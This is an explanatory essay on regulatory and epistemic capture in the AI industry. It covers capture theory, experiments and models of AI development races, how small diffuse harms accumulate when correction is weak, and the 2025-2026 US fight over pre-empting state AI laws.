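# Regulatory and Epistemic Capture in the AI Race, and How Small Harms Accumulate

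## What capture, racing and accumulated harm mean

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, oil and banking, and since about 2023 it has been a common accusation in disputes over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The related term epistemic capture means industry influence over research, data, measurement or media that shapes what the public and officials believe about a product.

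Both ideas are part of an argument about the effects of competition among frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies face race dynamics, meaning pressure to move faster or take more risk because rivals might get ahead. The argument is that racing encourages developers to seek influence over rules and evidence, that this influence slows the correction of harms, and that harms too small to provoke a response then add up to large damage.

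Someone could accept any one of these steps and reject the others. A race might push companies into lobbying that fails. Capture might be real, and courts and customers might still be able to correct the resulting harms. So each step needs its own evidence, which is hard to collect while "capture" can mean anything from a bribe to a dinner with a senator's aide.

### From Stigler to a two-part test

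The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with *The theory of economic regulation* by the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971). It argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and mostly serves its interests. Stigler was attacking the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He treated regulation as a product for sale. The state has the power to coerce, which no firm has, and an industry that wants to use that power gives political parties votes and money in return.

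Stigler thought an industry might want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. He argued that industries seldom choose cash because they would have to share it with every new firm that entered the business. The oil import quotas of his day, for example, cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, had they not had to share it with new firms. Control over entry keeps the benefit with existing firms, so the theory gives a special place to the incumbent, the firm already established in a market, which may gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

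Stigler's evidence was suggestive but rather thin. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, to loads of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, he found looser weight limits where more farms had trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less).

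Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that the truck figures can also be explained without it. A thinly populated state will have long railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Later events also counted against the strong version of the theory. Within a decade or so the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the barriers that incumbents had supposedly bought, while consumer and environmental movements won new rules that industry opposed. Stigler had conceded that a large industry does not always get what it wants.

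Later scholars kept the mechanism but dropped the claim that it operates "as a rule". *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on that later literature and gives the most useful definition for AI. A case counts as capture only if the policy outcome contravenes the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A bad law that officials wrote without any corporate help is not capture, and neither is a good law that a company lobbied for. Lobbying alone therefore doesn't prove capture, and Wei and colleagues consider some of it desirable because developers know things about their systems that regulators need to learn.

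Under this definition, capture can make regulation too strict or too weak. According to Wei and colleagues, most people who warn of capture in AI have in mind Stigler's picture, in which large companies back strict licensing to shut out small ones. It is also capture when a company benefits at the public's expense by getting a rule weakened, winning an exemption or preventing enforcement. Both accusations are common in AI policy, often against the same company, and they require different evidence.

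Barriers to entry call for particular caution as evidence of capture, because a useful rule can create one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. US drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the costs they imposed drove many smaller banks out of business. In such cases, greater safety may bring an advantage for incumbents, and one has to ask whether the safety justified that advantage before calling the outcome capture.

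The first test is weak because people disagree about the public interest. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. One expert will therefore see a law that slows innovation and prevents some harm as a success, and another will see it as a failure, even before they consider who lobbied for it.

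Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss (2013) remark in the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers often blame capture when regulation disappoints. In the book's conclusion, they distinguish strong capture, where a regulation does the public net harm, from weak capture, where it still does some good but serves the public less well than it could. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. A safety law that industry has watered down may still be better than no law, so lobbyists' influence on it is a poor reason to repeal it.

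### Capture of what people know

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) discusses epistemic capture alongside regulatory capture and divides the epistemic kind into academic and media forms.

Academic capture is industry influence over the production of scientific knowledge. Companies sponsor conferences, doctoral programmes and joint grants, and some researchers draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Most universities also lack the computing power to study large models, so their researchers depend on companies that have it. None of this requires anyone to falsify a result. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can simply support academics who already hold convenient views. This shifts the balance of published opinion even if each of those academics is sincere.

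Media capture affects journalism and public debate. Birhane and colleagues use the economist Joseph Stiglitz's list of its forms: ownership, financial incentives, censorship and cognitive capture, in which reporters come to see the world as their subjects do. They also cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles on AI in which nobody from civil society was among the 25 most-quoted people and organisations. In another analysis, technology company representatives supplied 67% of quotations in *New York Times* coverage of AI, and civil society 6%. These figures show whose views dominate the coverage, but not whether readers came away with false beliefs, since company staff are sometimes the people who know the subject.

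Information capture, which falls between regulatory and epistemic capture, is influence on policymakers through control of the facts, framing and volume of material that reach them. It affects officials directly, whereas epistemic capture affects the research and reporting that everyone uses. An official who relies on a company's selective briefing is subject to information capture. If the official then turns to seemingly independent literature and finds that the company paid for most of it, that is epistemic capture. Epistemic capture can do damage even when no rule changes, because customers, judges and engineers rely on the same literature.

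Conditions in AI seem to favor capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI meets all three. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for AI companies.

Yet one direct check on information capture counts against its simplest version, in which businesses capture agencies by burying them in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals had sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. If businesses were using this tactic, their comments should contain many citations. They contained fewer than those of every other group except private individuals. At equal length,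 comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses.

Trade associations complicate the finding. They usually speak for industry, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which led Tran and colleagues to suggest a division of labour between companies and their associations. Citation counts also measure what an agency receives and provide little evidence of what influences it. Comments are the most public channel, so a company with a sensitive argument to make would probably use another. Still, the result rules out heavy citation as the main route to influence, at least in this setting.

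### Two attempts to map capture in AI

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy specialists, most of them American. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, and four of the interviews were in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible mechanisms of influence and said which mattered most at the time.

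Agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Information management covers withholding awkward facts and publicising flattering ones; one interviewee gave the example of OpenAI disclosing less about its GPT-4 model than about earlier models. Media capture and the social or intellectual status of industry figures came up in seven interviews each. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, which fits what Tran and colleagues later found in the public comments.

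Agenda-setting is hard to see from outside because it often looks like ordinary debate. Interviewees said companies use the race as a lobbying argument, telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI arms race with China. They also said companies steer discussion into technical detail. The former staffer quoted above likened this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows more of them and can always produce new ones.

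The interviewees worried far more about weak or absent regulation than about rules designed to shut out rivals. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe that capture had already happened in US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against citing their study as if it had found otherwise.

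The sample was small and not random. The prompt table may have raised some of the counts, since people tend to recognise mechanisms they have just been shown. Above all, the interviews took place when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little to capture. The experts' relative calm in early 2024 is weak evidence about the legislative fights that followed.

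Birhane and colleagues reached a much darker view, writing that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They first built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who move between government and industry), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and debate. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most frequent groups were influence over knowledge and debate and evasion of the law. About half of the articles also included a narrative that might justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

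These totals depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Seventy-five were Reuters articles from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection of articles that the researchers had picked for dealing with capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door between government and industry in 24% and 5%. The Reuters set alone is a better guide to ordinary coverage, and the researchers still found at least one mechanism in 64 of its 75 articles.

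Even that figure depends heavily on interpretation. Two people labelled each article independently, and at first they chose the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on some but not all labels for 44, and on none for 35. Each pair then discussed every disagreement and kept the labels both could agree on. This is an accepted way to code texts, but so much initial disagreement suggests that another team might have reached a rather different count.

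A deeper mismatch with the two-part test is that the taxonomy includes hyping a technology, complaining of unfair rules and "government adopting industry framing". A company can do the first two without changing any policy, and a minister who repeats an industry argument may have yielded to pressure or may find the argument convincing. By the standard of Wei and colleagues, these are signs of attempted influence, and proving capture would still require showing a bad outcome and tracing it to the attempt. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their study is best read as a list of things to look for.

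The two studies differ in method and tone, but both found influence over framing and debate to be more prominent than the cruder tools of money and jobs. If they are right, anyone who looked for capture in AI only in donations and lobbying registers would miss much of it.

### Why small losses go unanswered

When industry influence produces a rule that costs the public money, the losers often do nothing to stop it, even in a democracy, where they usually far outnumber the winners. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested members of a large group will not work for their common interest unless something compels or rewards them individually, because each member would enjoy the result whether or not they helped, and one member's help makes almost no difference. Small groups overcome this problem more easily. The political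 scientist Elinor Ostrom describes Olson's argument as a challenge to the old democratic assumption that people who would jointly benefit from acting together will tend to do so.

Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over many people that no one victim has much reason to act. Suppose a company adds an unjustified charge of $3 a month to the bills of 60 million households. Each household loses $36 a year, and the company gains $2.16 billion. No household has reason to sue, because a morning spent on the paperwork would be worth more than $36. The company, however, could spend $50 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists to defend the charge, which is less than 3% of what it takes in from it.

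Stigler observed that when a policy harms each outsider only slightly, discovering the harm is not worth their effort. He also had slight evidence that victims behave differently when they are a concentrated group. Most of the licensed occupations he studied, such as barbers and pharmacists, served the general public, but veterinarians served livestock farmers, a compact and well-defined group that would bear the cost of any licensing. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population introduced veterinary licensing later.

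The problem also extends beyond money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives air pollution as a compelling case, because one person who pollutes less makes no noticeable difference and so has little reason to bother.

Diffuse harm does sometimes meet resistance. Econlib summarises Olson as arguing that organisers must give people incentives to join in and pay, and societies have found several ways to do this. A class action pools millions of small claims and pays the lawyers out of the total. Regulators are paid to deal with losses like the $36, and journalists and campaign groups make careers of pursuing them. The victims in the example depend almost completely on such institutions, so the company would profit from weakening those institutions or hiding the charge from them.

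### How unrepaired harm builds up

A simple model links capture to accumulation. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers and no data behind it. Let H be the stock of existing harm at some moment: unjustified charges not yet refunded, say, or false beliefs not yet put right. In each period courts, regulators, firms or users repair a share r of the stock, and new activity adds an amount a. The share r is the correction rate. Then

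H(next period) = (1 − r) × H + a.

The stock of harm, H, stops changing when repairs, r × H, equal additions, a, so it settles at a/r. With a = 10 and r = 0.5, it settles at 20. If r falls to 0.1, it settles at 100. Each period still adds ten units of new harm, but each unit now lasts ten periods on average instead of two.

The stock rises slowly. After r drops to 0.1, the stock goes from 20 to 28, then to about 35, then to about 42. It takes seven periods to cover half the distance to 100. An observer who checked after one period would see a modest increase and might reasonably conclude that the weaker enforcement had done little damage.

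The same amount of capture also adds more harm where correction is already weak. A drop in r from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the resting level only from 20 to 25, while an equal drop from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles it from 50 to 100. If r reaches zero, the stock grows without limit.

On this view, regulatory capture would lower r through weak enforcement, narrow powers or long delays. Epistemic capture would also lower r, because courts and agencies can repair only the harm they know about. Capture could raise a as well, if weak rules allowed more harmful products to be released. The two effects multiply, so doubling a and halving r leaves four times the stock of harm.

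The result depends on several assumptions that a critic could fairly challenge. The model treats r as fixed, but growing harm tends to attract reporters, lawyers and politicians. If r rises with H, the stock will level off well below a/r, and a scandal may clear much of it at once. A large backlog could also overwhelm the people who do the repairs, so that r falls as H rises and the harm exceeds what the formula implies. The model also adds harms together, with no threshold beyond which they reinforce one another. The accumulative hypothesis, on which many small AI harms could end in societal collapse, needs such a threshold.

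A low correction rate can also have causes other than capture. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, an example of old rules that technology companies had been able to break, in some cases for ten years. The interviewee said enforcers had not understood what was happening and had lacked the capacity to apply the old rules to the new systems. Harm accumulated as the model describes, with r close to zero for a decade. But if the interviewee is right, the causes were ignorance and a lack of staff, so the case fails the second half of the test for capture unless industry influence helped keep enforcers ignorant or understaffed.

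## Why racing developers seek influence over rules and evidence

Racing leads to capture only if it pushes developers into risks they would otherwise avoid and gives them a reason to influence the officials and researchers who might object. Game theorists have studied the risk-taking for more than a decade, and an experiment has now tested it. There is much less research on the link to lobbying.

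### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

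The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The design follows an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers move more slowly than unsafe ones and pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

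This game is hard to play safely because each player does best by being slightly less careful than the other, but both do badly if both keep trying to be the less careful one. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each, because each has a 90% chance of losing everything. But if one player always chooses Safe and the other chooses Unsafe once, the second player wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99.

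Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, after losing the rest mainly to time limits and a comprehension test. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and found no difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, did not predict how they raced.

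The researchers chose the analyses behind the findings about competition after seeing these null results. Players seemed to copy their rivals. Among those who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a second model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless than others.

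The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). When the researchers excluded each player's first move, the effect shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead appeared slightly more likely to choose it again. So the evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking is limited to careful players who are overtaken. That is a much narrower claim than the title makes, though it may well be the case that matters most for AI policy.

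The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the other player did, so some people may have chosen it for the money, with little thought to the race. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI company's mistakes often hurt other people. This difference should make a real company more willing to take risks than the players were. On the other hand, a real company has a reputation to lose and more time to decide than the two minutes the players had.

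Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, GPT-5-nano 17%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. They also ran races of three to five players with two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which resembles the human result. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

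The wording of the prompt affected the models' choices far more than the state of the race did. Changing the executive in the prompt from very cautious to very bold raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The study gives reason to be cautious about simulating companies with chatbots, and it adds little support for the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

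### Why theory predicts too much speed

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

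Suppose the leading team has a capability of 1.0 and its rival 0.8. If the rival drops all precautions, it scores 0.8, so the leader can maintain a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win. If the rival's capability is 0.95, the leader can keep less than 0.05, so closer races are more dangerous.

According to its abstract, *Racing to the precipice* also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and that teams take more risk when they know more about each other. This seems to conflict with the advice of Fernández Domingos and Han, who recommend transparency to calm a race. They could both be right if they concern different kinds of information, since a team may be reassured by proof that a rival is behaving safely but probably not by news that the rival is only a month behind.

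In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the causes of excess speed. Gan models three equal labs that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff.

In this model a lab that slows down loses ground in the contest for a commercial prize. It also enjoys only part of the benefit of its own caution, because a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. Gan calls this second problem the hazard externality. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if

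V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's other values (r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a month of delay must cut the hazard by about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no lab loses its place and the labs count the whole hazard, so the condition is V ≥ r, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore needs about 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as labs under a common rule do.

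The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when labs race, which the common rule lowers to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the reduction. If one removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, the contest accounts for 69% if removed first and 20% if removed second, for an average of 44%.

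These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into making models more capable. This choice partly builds in a large role for the contest. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads labs to put half their computing power into capability.

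The more durable lesson is that restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. By the same logic, the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

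Experts who don't rely on any one model also take racing seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Experts in the relevant area estimated the harm each of 24 kinds of risk was likely to cause by 2030. Competitive dynamics, defined as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

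The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6%, falling to about 7% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. That was one of the largest falls for any risk. The experts may have thought racing was unusually easy to restrain, though high estimates also have more room to fall. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. When members of the whole panel picked their three greatest worries, racing was not among the five most popular choices.

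### From racing to lobbying

Players in these models can choose Unsafe, but they can't change the rules, for example by persuading the experimenter to abolish the setback. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) covers some of the politics that the models leave out, although the race it describes is between policymakers and the industry as a whole.

Callander, a political economist at Stanford, points out that governments often learn what harm a technology does only after many people use it. By then the industry has grown and gained political power. How much power it has depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how much the public likes it, how much money it has and where its voters live. A policymaker who waits until the right rule is clear may be too late to pass it.

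Competition between developers would make this worse if it speeds up deployment, because the industry would grow faster while officials still needed time to learn. Callander does not make that argument, but it follows fairly directly from the essay. Callander does describe a political advantage for companies that enter a market early. They can lobby for technical standards that suit their approach, and later entrants may copy it because a different one would be open to political attack.

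Callander's account is a theory without data, and it explains why an industry gains power more fully than it explains why a race would make one company want to use that power. An invented example, using the odds in Gan's model, helps with the second question. Three labs are level in a race for a prize worth $30 billion, which only the winner will get. A proposed rule would delay each lab it covers by a year for outside testing. If legislators postpone the rule by a year, all three labs will finish before it applies. How much is the postponement worth to Lab A, one of the three?

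| Labs the rule covers | Lab A's chance of winning if the rule starts on time | Value of the postponement to Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 33% | $0.3 billion |
| Only Lab A | 17% | $5 billion |
| Only Lab A's rivals | 55% | A loss of $6.5 billion |

In Gan's model, only the differences between arrival dates affect the odds. A rule that covers everyone leaves Lab A's chance at one third, so postponing the rule only brings an expected $10 billion forward by a year, which is worth $0.3 billion at an interest rate of 3%. A rule that covers Lab A alone cuts its chance from 33% to 17%. Lab A could then gain by spending $50 million on lobbying if this raised the chance of postponement by one percentage point. The same spending would need to raise the chance by 17 points if the rule covered everyone.

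The race also has to be close for a rule covering one lab to make much difference. If Lab A were already three years behind, a rule covering it alone would lower its chance of winning by only about two percentage points. The example leaves out the cost of the tests, a year's lost sales and any benefit from greater safety, so a real company might care far more about a rule that covers every lab than these figures imply.

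The race gives companies little extra reason to oppose rules that bind all their rivals equally. In Gan's model they would even gain from such a rule if it could be enforced. But the race does give them a strong reason to fight over a rule's coverage, including size thresholds, exemptions and start dates, so they may lobby for a strict rule as easily as against one. Since no single government can bind every developer in the world, a company can nearly always say that a rule would help some rival abroad, and it may be right.

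Competition should also make each company especially protective of data about its own products, because a study showing that its chatbot misleads people may send its customers to competitors. If the study shows that all chatbots mislead people, no company's position in the race changes. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) reaches a related result with a formal model of a regulator who must decide whether to approve an innovation whose effects are known only to the firms developing it. In the model, more competition between firms makes it harder for the regulator to get the information she needs. This also hurts the firms, because she becomes less likely to approve the innovation.

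### Reasons to doubt the link

Companies lobby even when they aren't in a race. The regulator in Stigler's airline example kept newcomers out, and the airlines had good reason to preserve that protection. Callander's example of political money is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest contributor in the 2024 US elections although it wasn't racing to build advanced AI. A secure monopolist may lobby more effectively than a racing company, since it has profits to spend and doesn't have to share the benefits. Heavy lobbying by AI companies is therefore poor evidence that racing caused it. Better evidence would be lobbying that grew as the race tightened, or that concentrated on who a rule covers and when it starts.

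Rivalry can also divide an industry. In the example, Lab A and its competitors want opposite things whenever a rule affects them unevenly, so their efforts may partly cancel out. The US fight over state AI laws was somewhat similar, with AI money going to rival election funds. Callander hopes for such splits, because companies that lobby against each other may tell officials things that a united industry would keep quiet. Callander and Li's model is less optimistic about competition. The two views are compatible if competition for customers encourages secrecy while competition for political favour encourages disclosure, but an AI company usually competes for both at once.

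A third doubt is whether competition makes companies less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one developer sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking loses the agency money and damages its reputation, so each agency has a reason to pay for extra safety training.

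Competition gives firms a stronger reason to invest in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. When three firms sell fairly similar products, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given cost saving is worth about 1.7 times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry as a whole. The firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The labs in Gan's model race for a similar reason, since each hopes to take the prize from the others. Whether competition helps or harms safety thus depends largely on whether customers reward the faster firm or the more reliable one.

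Tsoy's result is less reassuring about frontier developers, who correspond to the supplier in the model. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it bargains with each firm over fees and collects only part of the value a safer model creates. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. Above all, the agencies invest in safety because accidents cost them money. If a chatbot's errors cost each customer a few dollars and nobody complains, the agency loses nothing and has no competitive reason to fix them.

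## The US fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Where competition gives companies no reason to fix a harm, the job falls to governments. In the United States, state governments have done most of it, because Congress has not passed a general law on AI. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the group's campaign. Much of the industry wants pre-emption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject.

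### From the moratorium to the RAISE Act

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The House passed the measure, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pushed a version in the Senate as part of that year's budget bill. Provisions in a budget bill have to concern spending or revenue, so Cruz's version made the restriction a condition of federal funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), it offered $500 million for AI development from a federal broadband programme, but only to states that did not regulate AI companies heavily. Democrats argued that the wording would also have let the Commerce Department take back some of the programme's existing $42.45 billion.

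On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because most of the moratorium's supporters must have voted to remove it too. They tried again within months through the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed in December. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, gave the main objection in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026): "you can't preempt something with nothing".

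President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and it barred states with such laws from some leftover broadband money. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would not override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI. Trump had argued on social media that 50 sets of state rules would let China catch up in the AI race. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had heard the same argument from lobbyists.

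An executive order can threaten states with lawsuits and lost money, but it can't override their laws. Even those threats developed slowly. By May 2026, the task force existed but the Commerce Department's list had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

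By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI Act, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over. The state acted before any court ruled, and the new law relies mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

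In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia unseated a state senator in the June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

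New York kept its law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblyman. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to soften it. For example, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

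### What pre-emption would remove

California and Illinois have also passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the federal bills of 2026 mostly concern what should happen to these three states' laws. In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. In November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan announced a rewrite that Obernolte has not joined. Two further proposals followed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's. As of 4 December 2026, none of them was law.

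| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | States' own AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | State duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects, plus emergency orders to restrict a model |
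| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 rewrite) | Only laws less protective than the bill | Similar duties, with wider incident reporting |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | No stronger state law | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by two Democrats and a Republican) | No stronger state law | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability for harm to third parties |

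The July version would have replaced state rules with federal ones, so calling it deregulation is misleading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general could help enforce. States would have lost the power to go beyond the federal rules. There could also have been a gap before federal rules replaced the state ones, since the bill gave officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the replacements were ready.

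The FRONTIER Act would do little about diffuse harm. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that costs each of 60 million users a few dollars would not qualify. The July bill left most state laws on such harm in place, including laws that protect minors, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws that apply to every industry.

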